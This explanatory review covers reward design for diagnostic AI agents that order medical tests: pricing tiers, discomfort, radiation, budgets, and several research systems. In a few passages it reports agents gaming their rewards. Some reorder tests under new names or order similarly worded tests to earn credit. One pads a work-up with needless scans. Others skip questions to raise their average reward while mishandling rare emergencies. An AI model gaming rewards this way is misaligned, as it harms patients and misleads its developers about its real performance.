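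The price of an endoscopy depends on where the doctor does it. Under the proposed 2026 rates, Medicare would pay $323.85 for one in a doctor's office. In a surgery centre it would pay about $612, of which $110.96 would go to the doctor and $500.75 to the centre, according to *2026 ASC Proposed Rule Payment Analysis*. Prices also change over time, and Medicare's fee for a diagnostic colonoscopy in an office rose by 15.4% in 2026. Becker's ASC's *GI procedure pay* reports that the proposal would raise office endoscopy fees by 16% on average and cut those in surgery centres and hospital outpatient departments by 8%. Despite these differences, an endoscopy stays in the high tier if the developer counts the whole payment, but counting only the doctor's $110.96 would put it in the medium tier.

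Hsu and colleagues used the Medicare schedules to price the tests their agents ordered in 100 cases. The tests cost an average of $1,011 per case for their trained model, 13% less than the $1,162 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers call the estimates directional because costs vary between institutions, countries and insurance plans. Some of that variation cancels out when two models order similar tests, but the 13% gap could easily disappear if one model ordered more endoscopies and the patients had them in surgery centres.

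Tiers also keep one expensive test from outweighing the rest of the reward. If penalties were proportional to fees and a blood count carried a penalty of 0.05, the penalty for an unneeded MRI would be 1.26, more than the reward for a correct diagnosis. The agent would learn never to risk ordering one. Scaling all the penalties down would make those for cheap tests too small. Dark Daily reports that Medicare pays thousands of dollars for some blood tests for cancer. If a $5,000 test carried a penalty of 0.1, the penalty for a blood count would be less than 0.0002, and the agent could order hundreds of them with little effect on its reward. *ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does divide each price by that of the most expensive option, but its agent chooses from at most four kinds of evidence, whereas MedExAgent's options range from swabs to surgical exploration.

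A logarithmic scale could also compress prices, starting at 1 for an $8 test and rising by 1 for each tenfold increase in price. The blood count would score 1.0, the X-ray 1.6, the MRI 2.4, the liver biopsy 2.6 and the endoscopy 2.6. A 15% change in price would move a test's score by only 0.06, and no test would jump a whole step because its fee rose by two dollars. The scale has most of the advantages of tiers and needs no cut-offs, but a doctor would find it harder to check at a glance.

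Any compression of prices distorts the agent's choice of tests. In decision theory, a test should be worth its actual price, so if an MRI costs 25 times as much as a blood count, the agent should require 25 times as much benefit from it. With tiers, it requires only a third more. Depending on the cost weight, the agent will tend to be too strict with cheap tests, too lenient with expensive ones, or both.

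Simplicity is a good argument for tiers, because more detailed price lists create work and loopholes. *EvoClinician* (2026), which describes a diagnostic agent with a price for every action, recommends that the price list recognise alternative names for each test, so that an agent can't avoid a charge by rewording its request, and that it set a fixed default price for unlisted tests. MedExAgent doesn't need these precautions because it has to choose from a menu.

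### Better measures of discomfort

Asking patients is an alternative to judging discomfort by how an exam enters the body. In *Comparison of Patient and Practitioner Assessments of Pain from Commonly Performed Emergency Department Procedures*, Singer, Richman and colleagues (1999) had emergency patients rate the pain of procedures they had just undergone. Patients rated a tube passed through the nose into the stomach as the most painful, ahead of draining an abscess, which involves a cut. On MedExAgent's scale, the tube would probably share tier 2 with a swab because it goes through a natural opening and breaks no skin.

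The burden of a test includes preparation and worry as well as pain. Before a colonoscopy, a patient typically spends an evening taking laxatives, and after a biopsy, a patient may spend a week worrying about the result. The Testing Morbidities Index covers the physical and mental effects of a test before, during and after it. Swan, Kong and colleagues (2013) worked out how to score it in *Patient and Societal Value Functions for the Testing Morbidities Index*, using the preferences of breast biopsy patients and members of the public. They also linked the scores to the scale from death to full health that underlies QALYs.

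That link would let a developer measure discomfort and money in the same unit. At $100,000 per QALY, the value that Böttcher and Felder used, a day of full health is worth $274. If a liver biopsy were as bad for a patient as losing one such day, its discomfort would be valued at about the same amount as its fee. This exchange rate still depends on the value of a QALY, but people can discuss it, whereas the one it replaces comes from how the tiers are numbered.

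Machine-learning researchers have used surveys for this purpose before. In *Cost-Sensitive Diagnosis and Learning Leveraging Public Health Data*, Kachuee, Karkkainen and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for training programs to predict diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure while collecting as little information as possible. They set each item's cost by how inconvenient people found it to provide. Their approach predates diagnostic agents built on large language models, but unlike MedExAgent's reward, it also assigns a cost to answering questions.

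### Radiation

Neither of MedExAgent's scales includes radiation. An X-ray and an MRI are both in discomfort tier 1, although only the X-ray exposes the patient to radiation that can cause cancer. This hardly matters for a chest X-ray, because the dose is tiny, but a chest CT delivers roughly a hundred times as much.

Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* that the roughly 93 million CT examinations carried out in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or about one for every 900 examinations. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on risk models derived largely from people exposed to other sources of radiation, such as atomic bomb survivors. The risk from the same scan is also higher for a child than for an old person.

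Even so, by a rough calculation, radiation could matter more than the fee. If each of these cancers took five QALYs from the patient, the average loss per CT would be about 0.0055 QALYs, worth roughly $550 at $100,000 per QALY. Medicare pays $132.60 for a chest CT without contrast. Discounting for harm that is decades away would reduce the $550, perhaps by half or more, but the discounted figure would probably still exceed the fee.

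The omission pushes the agent towards the riskier scan. Medicare pays $106.55 for a head CT without contrast, which is in the medium money tier under the assumed cut-offs, so the penalty for an unneeded one is 0.050. The penalty for an unneeded brain MRI is 0.067. If the agent is unsure which of the two scans is in the source case, the penalty favours the CT, which uses radiation. Replacing the tiers with dollar prices would have the same effect, so finer money tiers would not help.

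Ma and colleagues list the radiation dose, price, duration in minutes, invasiveness (from 1 to 5) and patient burden of each test in their system, but only the price enters their reward. The list suggests that collecting such data for a short menu of tests is feasible, and that deciding how much each measure should count is harder.

### What the agent never pays for

MedExAgent does not penalise delay, so a test whose result takes a week is scored no worse than one that takes ten minutes. *EvoClinician* adds a base penalty for every turn of the consultation, which discourages long work-ups but treats all turns alike. ED-Copilot, a system for emergency departments, measures the hours that tests take.

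The agent also isn't penalised for cascades of follow-up care, because unneeded tests in its simulator never give false positives. Medicare pays $16.80 for a TSH test whether the result reassures a tired patient or leads to years of tablets she doesn't need. In a real clinic, the later care can easily cost more than the test.

A scan's fee includes only part of the staff time involved. Its RVUs cover the radiologist who reads the scan and the people who run the machine, but not the time a doctor spends explaining an ambiguous shadow to a frightened patient. They also leave out the extra month another patient might wait because an unneeded scan took her slot. That wait depends on how busy the scanner is, so it differs between hospitals and even between days of the week.

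MedExAgent's discomfort tiers don't account for the patient's own preferences. A claustrophobic person might choose a blood draw over an MRI, though the MRI is in the lower tier. De Marco and colleagues' point about alternatives also applies. A biopsy may seem minor to someone who would otherwise need exploratory surgery, but serious to someone who could safely wait. Yet biopsy and exploratory surgery are both in tier 3, and waiting has no tier. An agent could ask patients what they mind most and adjust the penalty, but MedExAgent's reward wouldn't encourage it to ask.

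### Whose money a fee schedule measures

A Medicare fee is the price that one large public insurer has agreed to pay for a test, not a measure of what the test costs to perform. Physician fees depend partly on politics. According to the American College of Cardiology, an act of Congress accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the increase in the 2026 conversion factor, and Medicare also lowered the work units for many services on the assumption that doctors become more efficient. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, bases most laboratory fees on the weighted median of what private insurers pay, according to its *Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule* page. MedExAgent's money tiers therefore combine prices that Medicare sets in two different ways.

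The cost of a test depends on whose cost is being counted. A laboratory that already has the patient's blood spends very little beyond the chemicals to run one more routine test. An unneeded MRI brings in income for a hospital that Medicare pays per scan, but it is an expense for one that receives a fixed sum per admission. Nori and colleagues price tests in dollars using standard billing codes. Their figures, like those of Gao and colleagues, suit an insurer best. A developer who wanted to protect patients from bills would need different figures.

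Under standard Medicare rules, a patient who has met her yearly deductible pays 20% of the approved fee for a scan and usually nothing for a laboratory test. The brain MRI would cost her about $39 and the blood count nothing, unless she has extra insurance that covers her share. An uninsured patient might have to pay full price for both, possibly much more than Medicare's rate. The five exams probably rank in a similar order for all of these people, which is another reason to use tiers. But how much a step on the money scale should count against a step in discomfort depends on who is paying. A $195 scan is a trivial expense for an insurer with millions of members, but for an uninsured patient the price may be a better reason to skip the test than the needle.

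## Other ways to make an agent economical with tests

Developers have also limited the tests that diagnostic agents order by setting a budget, rewarding agents for ordering the tests that doctors ordered, withholding credit for tests that led them away from the correct diagnosis, and having a model check costs while the agent works. Checking costs produced the largest saving by an agent built on a modern language model, cutting spending by about 70% without lowering accuracy or requiring training. These methods do not need MedExAgent's tiers, but each needs something else in advance, such as a price list, a budget or a reference work-up.

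### Budgets and trade-off curves

A hospital manager can probably set a testing budget more easily than put a value on a correct diagnosis. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, therefore looked for the best policy at every possible budget. Their program starts with a patient's basic details, then at each step either orders a panel of laboratory tests or ends the case by predicting whether the patient has the condition.

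Yu and colleagues maximise the F1 score, calculated over patients rather than tests. Accuracy would be a poor target because in some clinical datasets fewer than 5% of patients have the condition, so a program that always answered no would be right more than 95% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot maximise F1 directly, because F1 depends on totals across all patients and is not a sum of rewards for single cases.

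They get round the problem in two steps. F1 rises with the number of true positives and with the number of true negatives. The best policy within a budget must therefore produce the most true negatives of any policy that stays within the budget and finds at least as many true positives. A standard result in optimisation, minimax duality, then converts both limits into prices. Whatever the budget, the best policy maximises

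TN + λ × TP − w × Cost

for some λ and w of zero or more. TN and TP are the shares of patients who are true negatives and true positives, and Cost is the average spending per patient. The budget has become a cost weight, w. A developer can start from either, but has to train the program at many weights to find out how much it spends at each.

This budget limits average spending across patients, not spending on each patient. Suppose half the patients in the earlier two-disease example have an 80% chance of disease A and the other half a 95% chance, both mistakes are equally bad, and the budget allows one test for every two patients. The best policy tests everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, and is right 92.5% of the time. Any penalty between 0 and 0.10 per test leads to the same policy. A limit of one test per patient would still let the agent test the second group, where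 the test is worthless.

Yu and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, including predicting death from sepsis and diagnosing acute kidney injury. It matched or beat existing methods while spending up to 85% less on tests.

*ED-Copilot* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adopted this objective but penalised time instead of money. The program suggests laboratory tests for emergency patients and predicts which of them will die in hospital or need intensive care within 12 hours. Its tests took an average of 125 minutes per patient, compared with 265 minutes for all the tests the doctors had ordered. Its predictions were at least as good as those of the best program that used all the results (F1 of 0.413 against 0.394).

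However, patients would not necessarily wait half as long. Sun and colleagues add up the tests' times as if the laboratory ran them one after another, but doctors often order several at once, and the patient then waits only for the slowest. Dropping a 30-minute test that runs alongside a 60-minute one would not shorten the wait.

They also measured performance under different time limits. Predictions of death or intensive care kept improving as the limit rose, whereas predictions of a stay longer than 24 hours were best after only a few tests. The right limit can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted.

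The program could choose only tests that the patient had received, because no results existed for the others. In one experiment Sun and colleagues lifted this restriction, entering a zero for each missing result but still counting the time the test would have taken. The program then did worse under tight limits but caught up as the limits rose.

Both programs are now mainly of historical interest because neither can read a scan report. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2023 method on patients with four abdominal diseases. The method averaged 37% accuracy across the four and missed every inflamed gallbladder. Later agents use larger language models that can read scan reports, but most of their developers publish results for one or two settings rather than the whole curve.

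### Prices and confidence trained together

Bani-Harouni and colleagues built an agent, LA-CDM, for the same four diseases: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and pancreatitis. They used the records of 2,400 hospital patients. One language model has two roles. The "hypothesis agent" names the most likely disease and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The "decision agent" uses that hypothesis to decide whether to order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

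Training rotates through three objectives, with a hundred steps on each: choosing tests, making the right diagnosis from whatever results are available, and judging confidence in that diagnosis. If the model states its confidence as a fraction c, the confidence reward is log(c) when the diagnosis is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. A model that is right 60% of the time scores −0.67 on average if it states 60%, and −0.98 if it states 90%. Well-judged confidence gives the model a better basis for deciding when to stop testing.

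When choosing tests, the model gains a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis, loses points for a wrong one, and loses points for each test in proportion to the hospital's list price. Bani-Harouni and colleagues scaled the prices so that ordering every test on the menu, a total of $9,890, uses up exactly the reward for a correct diagnosis. An MRI, at $4,866, therefore takes away 49% of that reward, a CT scan 13% and a blood count less than 1%. An agent that orders every test and diagnoses correctly still scores higher than one that gets the diagnosis wrong.

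With this scaling, the penalty for a test depends on which other tests are available. If the hospital took MRI off the list, the total would fall to $5,024 and the penalty for a CT scan would double to 26% of the reward, even though the scan and the patients were the same.

| | Mean accuracy over the four diseases | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM, untrained | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| LA-CDM, trained without prices | 82.3% | $1,428 |
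| LA-CDM, trained with prices | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Same base model, trained to diagnose from all available results | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Training with prices lowered spending by 9%. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, which could be chance in a test set of about 240 patients. The model that received every result was right about 11 points more often than either trained agent. Some of that gap may come from the difference in training, but the agents probably also skipped tests that would have helped. Prices cannot be the main reason, because the agent trained without them fell short by nearly as much. In one failed case, LA-CDM became too sure of a wrong diagnosis too early.

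Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested what happens when a test's penalty is set wrongly. Small changes, of the kind found between hospitals, made little difference. They then set the penalty for a blood count at 10, when every other test had a penalty below 1. After retraining, the agent ordered blood counts for 2.5% of patients, down from 19.2%, and its F1 score, averaged over the diseases, fell from 81.3 to 77.8. It became less accurate for patients whose diagnosis depended on a blood count.

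LA-CDM, like ED-Copilot, can only get results for tests that the patient actually had. If it requests any other test, it is told that the test is unavailable. It can therefore learn to skip tests that the doctors ordered, but not to add useful ones that they didn't.

### Matching the tests that doctors ordered

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, avoided that limitation by training a second model, DiagGym, to generate the missing results. DiagGym was trained on about 114,000 hospital records to produce a plausible result for any test, given the patient's history and true diagnosis. Three physicians examined 100 of its sequences of results, and a majority found 95 of them consistent. An agent that orders a scan missing from the patient's record therefore receives an informative result, whereas MedExAgent would receive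 "No significant findings".

The agent, DiagAgent, earns a reward with three terms:

Reward = diagnosis score + 0.5 × test match + turn bonus

The diagnosis score is 1 or 0. The test match is the F1 score between the tests the agent ordered and a reference work-up. The turn bonus is 0.1 if it finishes within 12 turns and 0 otherwise.

The bonus is the same for two turns as for twelve, so it discourages only very long work-ups. The incentive to limit testing comes mostly from the test match. If the reference work-up has four tests and the agent orders those four and one other, the match falls from 1 to 0.89 and the reward falls by 0.056. Leaving out one of the four lowers the reward slightly more, by 0.071. The reward doesn't depend on price, so an unneeded MRI lowers it as much as an unneeded blood count.

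A language model built the reference work-ups by selecting the tests in each patient's record that were most informative about the final diagnosis and dropping routine ones. This removes some of the unnecessary tests that MedExAgent's reward counts as necessary. But the model had access to the diagnosis when it selected the tests, so the work-ups have the same hindsight problem as published case reports.

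The table gives the results for the smallest version of DiagAgent, with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Average turns | Test match (F1) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full imitation of reference work-ups | 7.98 | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| Short imitation stage only | 8.36 | 35.4% | 36.1% |
| Short stage, then reward for diagnosis | 4.46 | 32.8% | 60.4% |
| Short stage, then reward for diagnosis and test match | 5.45 | 43.9% | 61.5% |

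Rewarding DiagAgent for the right diagnosis, with no penalty for tests, nearly halved the number of turns it took. It may have learned to stop because an agent that runs out of turns has no diagnosis to score. When Gao and colleagues removed MedExAgent's cost penalty, however, it ordered more tests and made worse diagnoses. Rewarding only the diagnosis does not always lead to over-testing, and something particular to MedExAgent's training may explain its result.

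Adding the test match made the agent order more tests and barely changed its accuracy. It mainly helped the agent choose tests that doctors would recognise.

DiagAgent also took more turns than most untrained models. Its 14-billion-parameter version averaged 6.66, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3. In Aran's study, models that wrote a complete plan for an ordinary visit ordered too much, but models asked to request one test at a time for hospital patients seem to stop too soon. A developer needs to know which fault an agent has before adding a penalty for unnecessary tests, because the penalty can correct only over-ordering.

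### Credit only for tests that help

A recorded test may not help the diagnosis, and an agent may misread the result of a useful one. Hsu and colleagues therefore reward a recorded test only if the agent's next diagnosis is no further from the truth than its previous one. Some other rewards give credit for a test that makes the agent less uncertain, whether or not its diagnosis gets closer to the truth.

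They measure distance on PrimeKG, a published map of medical knowledge that links related diseases. The distance between two diseases is the smallest number of links that connect them, and it is zero when the agent has the right diagnosis. The test score is then:

Test score = recorded tests that earned credit / all tests that the agent ordered or the record contains

Suppose the tired patient's record contains eight tests, and the agent orders three of them and one other. The denominator is nine, so the score is 3/9, or 0.33. Without the unrecorded test, the denominator would be eight and the score would be 3/8, or 0.375. If the agent switched from an overactive thyroid to depression after one of the three recorded tests, it moved away from the true diagnosis of hypothyroidism, so that test loses its credit and the score drops from 3/9 to 2/9, or 0.22.

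A correct diagnosis adds 1 to the reward, and the test score can add at most 0.4. Once the agent reaches that cap, it gains nothing from ordering the remaining tests on the list, unlike MedExAgent, which earns more for every recorded test. The reward also includes a small penalty for repeated tests, because the agent had begun to reorder the same test under different names.

Hsu and colleagues compared this reward with one that credited every recorded test. With this reward, the share of tests after which the agent's diagnosis got worse fell from 15.2% to 4.6%, but the share after which it got better barely changed, from 34.7% to 35.1%. The drop was matched almost entirely by a rise in tests that left the diagnosis no better or worse, from about 50% to 60%.

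That result may mean that the agent became better at interpreting test results, or that it became less likely to revise its diagnosis, since an agent that never does so keeps the credit for every recorded test. Accuracy was 77% against 75% on one set of cases and 73% with either reward on the other, so any reluctance to revise did not visibly reduce accuracy. The 60% of tests that changed nothing were not necessarily wasted, because a test can rule out a rival diagnosis without changing the leading one.

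A stricter rule would credit only tests that bring the agent closer to the correct diagnosis. Hsu and colleagues rejected it partly because it would penalise an agent that was right from the start, and partly because it might teach the agent to keep switching diagnoses to earn more credit.

The agent's 13% saving over o3-mini looks better beside the accuracies on the same 100 cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average turns | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
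|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 46% | 3.0 | $841 | $1,827 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 62% | 4.1 | $1,162 | $1,875 |
| Trained agent | 70% | 4.1 | $1,011 | $1,444 |

Training raised spending by $170 per case and produced 24 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases, or about $710 for each additional correct diagnosis. The agent spent less than the untrained model up to the fourth turn, but more in total because it continued for more turns. The reward contains no prices, so the agent's advantage over o3-mini is a by-product of choosing tests better. The agent could equally have learned to prefer expensive tests if those were in the case reports.

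Hsu and colleagues also tried two variants that failed. When they gave partial credit for tests that resembled recorded ones, the agent learned to order tests with similar descriptions that answered different questions. Without a term to keep its choices varied, the agent tended to order the same common panels for every patient. Such an agent may still match a fair number of records, even though it is no longer choosing tests to suit the patient.

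Gaps in the record still affect this method. If a patient's case report omits a routine test, the simulator returns no result, and the agent uses up one of its eight turns.

### Caps on the work-up and referral to a human

The simplest restraint is a fixed limit on the number of steps the agent may take. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on questions, work-up turns and literature searches. A work-up turn can be an examination, a test, a specialist consultation or a search. Early in training, the agent is allowed four questions, ten work-up turns and one literature search. The limits rise in stages to ten questions, twenty work-up turns and three literature searches.

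Within those limits, the reward encourages more investigation. Zhan and colleagues worry about agents that guess correctly without evidence, so they scale the reward for a diagnosis by how many of the available images the agent has had a specialist report on:

Reward = diagnosis score × (0.10 + 0.90 × √share of reports obtained)

A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1.00 with all of them. This is nearly the opposite of a cost penalty, because an agent that already has the answer can raise its reward by ordering the remaining scans.

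As one would expect, the agent used more work-up turns after reinforcement learning, rising from 10.2 to 17.8 per case, close to the cap of twenty. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 37.1%, but the number of actions that revealed anything new rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Some of the extra turns were searches, which that count excludes, but many must have been repeats or dead ends. GPT-5 revealed as much new information in 12.8 work-up turns and was right in 54.2% of cases.

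The agent also became worse at noticing when an image was wrong. When Zhan and colleagues swapped in a picture of another part of the body, the agent caught 73% of the swaps before reinforcement learning and 53% afterwards. They suggest that the training put too little weight on telling different kinds of mismatch apart.

A more promising idea is to let the agent give up and refer the patient to a human. Referral earns up to 0.45 if Zhan and colleagues have marked the case as too hard, and loses 0.05 otherwise. Suppose the agent thinks it would have a 20% chance of a correct diagnosis after seeing every report, for an average reward of 0.20. Referral is then the better choice if the chance that the case is marked as too hard is above 50%. The reward for referral does not depend on how many tests came first, so the agent could in principle refer a patient before ordering a long series of scans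 that it would be unable to interpret. The other agents in this section cannot refer patients, so when testing is penalised they can only order another test or guess.

A case is marked as too hard if several configurations of two existing models failed to diagnose it, even with all the evidence. This is a weakness because a better model could diagnose some of those cases, and training on these labels would then teach it to refer patients it could have helped.

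### Checking the bill during the work-up

Nori and colleagues' benchmark of published cases, SDBench, also keeps a running total of costs. A $300 visit fee covers questions to the patient, and each test adds its price. Their own system for the benchmark, MAI-DxO, uses instructions to restrain the language model, without changing the model itself. The model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one proposes tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis and one checks for errors. The fifth looks for cheaper tests that would provide the same information and objects to expensive ones that would add little. In one version, the panel also has a budget and can cancel a test after seeing its estimated price.

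| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | about $3,000 |
| OpenAI's o3 by itself | 79% | about $7,900 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 82% | about $4,700 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 86% | about $7,200 |

All three versions of MAI-DxO in the table use o3, so comparing them with o3 alone is fair. With MAI-DxO, the same model spent 70% less and was right slightly more often. Aran's team got a smaller reduction from telling models to be frugal, perhaps because a general instruction gives a model no reason to question any particular test. MAI-DxO's panel includes a member whose job is to object to each test order.

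The comparison with physicians is much weaker. Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools, which doctors normally use for difficult cases. The physicians were also generalists, who would usually refer such cases to a specialist. Their 20% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how doctors perform in practice. Their average cost of $3,000 is also a poor standard for economical testing, because a doctor who cannot look up a rare disease may order tests at random or give up early.

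Reporting several versions of the system shows how much extra accuracy costs. Going from the budgeted panel to the combined panels adds about $4,800 per case and raises accuracy by less than six percentage points, or roughly $86,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. LA-CDM's training values a correct diagnosis at $9,890 plus the penalty for a wrong one. At that value the extra spending would probably not be worthwhile, though a patient with a rare but curable disease might disagree.

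*Salus*, a system presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trains a similar division of labour. One part considers possible diseases, another decides whether the agent needs more evidence, and a third proposes tests. Its developers were concerned about agents that stop too early, miss rare but serious conditions, or choose the wrong tests. On their own set of complex cases, a fairly small open model trained this way diagnosed the cases more accurately than much larger systems. Separating the decision to continue from the choice of test makes sense, because the agent that Meincke and colleagues studied chose informative tests first but had no rule for when to stop.

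### What each method needs to know in advance

| Method | Needed in advance | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (the 2023 method, ED-Copilot) | The price or duration of each test, and how much to spend in total | The agent drops useful tests or keeps useless ones |
| Prices in the reward (LA-CDM) | The price of each test, and the full menu | The agent avoids an overpriced test even for patients who need it |
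| Test match (DiagAgent) | A reference work-up for every case | The agent loses reward for sensible tests and earns it for redundant ones |
| Credit for useful tests (MedAction) | A reference work-up and a map of how diseases are related | The agent can lose credit for a good test, or keep it for a useless one |
| Caps and referral (TrustMed-RL) | A limit on turns, and a list of cases that are too hard | Hard cases end too early, or the agent refers patients it could diagnose |
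| Cost check during use (MAI-DxO) | Prices, and a budget if there is one | The panel rejects the wrong tests until somebody corrects the list |

Prices are the easiest of these to get right. They are public, anyone can compare them with a bill, and LA-CDM's results hardly changed when they were slightly wrong. A hospital that uses MAI-DxO can correct a price in its list the same day, whereas a trained agent has to be retrained. But a price list doesn't show which patients need an expensive scan, so that knowledge has to come from the language model or from the reward for a correct diagnosis.

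An error in the budget does the most harm to patients with the longest work-ups, who are probably the hardest to diagnose. A limit on average spending is safer than a cap on each case, because the agent can save on simple cases and spend the money on difficult ones.

Mistakes in a reference work-up are the hardest to notice because developers usually test an agent against lists made in the same way as the training lists. An agent that has learned to omit a useful test therefore scores well for omitting it. Diagnostic accuracy provides some check, but only if the evaluation includes enough patients whose diagnosis depended on that test. Qiu and colleagues added a partly independent check by having physicians write and weight their own criteria for 399 cases. On the hospital cases in this set, the larger DiagAgent met 32.9% of the weighted criteria, partly because the physicians also gave credit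 for emergency treatment, which the agent had never learned to provide. It still scored about eight percentage points higher than the best untrained model.

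## How a price on tests can cause missed diagnoses

A price on tests can make an agent miss disease even when the price is reasonable. Skipping a test saves a little in every case, so ordering fewer tests is the easiest way to raise the reward. The skipped tests may matter only for a few patients with a dangerous disease, and those patients hardly affect the average reward. In the clearest demonstration, Murphy and Saenz trained an agent whose average reward rose while its results for high-risk patients got worse, though the evaluation included only two such patients.

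### Three simulated clinics

The agent works in three simulated clinics. In one it assesses acute chest or abdominal pain, in another it reviews requests to renew a prescription, and in the third it sets the dose of a blood thinner. Each patient has a hidden level of risk and a fixed set of findings, which the agent can see only by asking for them one at a time. A "question" may concern a symptom or a test result, such as an electrocardiogram, and always costs 0.03. The agent ends the case by choosing an action, such as admitting the patient or starting emergency treatment. Its reward is:

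Reward = value of the action for that patient − 0.03 × number of questions

Murphy and Saenz wrote the table of values themselves, without having clinical experts validate it. They calculated that the optimal policy in the pain clinic uses roughly 3.9 questions per patient.

They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical language model, on 300 simulated cases, using GRPO with eight attempts per case. The table gives the average reward on 60 new cases in the pain clinic. The second and third rows are averages over three training runs, and the last two come from a single run.

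| Training | Reward, all patients | Reward, high-risk patients | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome minus price | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus credit for reducing uncertainty | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Questions and decisions trained separately, best point | 0.329 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Questions and decisions trained separately, final | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

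Training on outcome minus price raised the average reward by 0.034. About 0.02 of that, more than half, came from asking fewer questions. The agent already asked too few questions before training, and afterwards it asked fewer than half as many as the optimal policy.

A price of 0.03 is therefore not too high in itself, since the optimal policy faces the same price and still asks 3.9 questions. More likely, the agent had not learned to use the answers. Until an agent learns to do so, each question lowers its reward without improving its diagnosis.

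The evidence on high-risk patients is thin, as it comes from only two. Before training, the agent came within 0.03 of the optimal reward for one of them at least once in twelve attempts. After training with a reward of outcome minus price, it no longer did so in one of three runs. Murphy and Saenz call the decline an illustration rather than a precise estimate. They also designed the pain clinic so that emergency treatment requires several supporting findings, which makes stopping tests early especially harmful there. The 35 patients at moderate risk did slightly better after this training.

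The prescription clinic shows a similar pattern, though with only seven high-risk patients and a single training run. After learning to imitate model conversations, the agent asked 2.8 questions per case and earned a reward of 0.195 on high-risk patients. Reinforcement learning then cut the questions to 1.3 per case. The average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the reward on high-risk patients fell to 0.032, below the untrained model's 0.151.

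In the dosing clinic, training halved the number of questions the agent asked, from 2.8 to 1.4, yet the reward for patients at high risk of a blood clot rose from 0.396 to 0.627. The agent had become more aggressive in treating patients, which suits those who are likely to have a clot. It had not become better at telling who needed the drug, and the average reward across all patients barely changed. Penalising questions seems to push an agent towards whatever action works best with little information, and whether that harms high-risk patients depends on the action.

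### Why rare emergencies count for so little

One of the two high-risk patients in the pain clinic had abdominal pain. The optimal policy asks four questions, starts emergency treatment and earns 0.83. The agent trained on outcome minus price most often asked one question, admitted the patient and earned 0.17.

Suppose an agent makes this mistake with both high-risk patients, which lowers the average over 60 patients by 0.022. If it also asks the other 58 patients three fewer questions each and still chooses the same actions, that raises the average by 0.087. The net gain is 0.065, even though the agent mishandles every emergency. In the actual simulation, some of the other patients need those questions too, so the optimal policy asks them, but the agent has to discover this by trial and error.

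The usual version of GRPO makes the imbalance worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1, as with the needless MRI in MedExAgent's reward. Suppose the agent asks three needless questions, for a penalty of 0.09, in half of its attempts at a healthy patient, and misses the emergency in half of its attempts at that case. Avoiding the needless questions then affects training as strongly as recognising the emergency, and there are far more healthy patients.

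As a safeguard, Zhan and colleagues never divide by less than 0.125 in their own training. With that rule, the healthy patient's advantages would shrink to about ±0.36 and the emergency's would stay at ±1. The same imbalance may have contributed to MedExAgent's worse diagnoses without its tool-match score, when nothing offset the cost penalty.

### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz tried to correct early stopping by giving the agent credit for informative questions during training. They measure uncertainty about the patient's risk by its entropy, which is zero when the risk is certain and highest when all levels are equally likely. The training reward becomes:

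Training reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions + credit weight × total fall in entropy

They left the credit out when testing the agent, so it could score better only by handling patients better. In the pain clinic, with a credit weight of 0.2, the average reward rose to 0.313, and the reward on high-risk patients was 0.157, about the same as before any training. The gain was clearest among the 35 moderate-risk patients. The agent got close to the optimal reward at least once in twelve attempts for 67% of them, compared with 38% after training on outcome minus price. It still asked only 2.1 questions on average, and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the high-risk patients.

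The credit has to be large enough to offset the price of a question. In the dosing clinic, a useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33, so a credit weight of about 0.09 would offset the price of 0.03. The table shows results for weights above and below 0.09, with one run per weight. The optimal policy asks about 2.8 questions.

| Credit weight | Credit for a useful question | Credit minus price | Questions per case | Reward, all patients |
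|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.030 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | −0.020 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | +0.003 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | +0.036 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

In theory, a credit smaller than the penalty should still help, because it reduces the net penalty for useful questions. But the agent learns a question's benefit only from the outcome of the whole case, while the penalty is the same every time, so it learns the penalty much faster. At a credit weight of 0.03, a useful question still immediately reduces the reward by 0.02, and the agent learned to avoid questions. At 0.1, the credit roughly cancels the penalty. At 0.2, the agent gains reward by asking even when the answer cannot affect its decision, and it asked too many questions.

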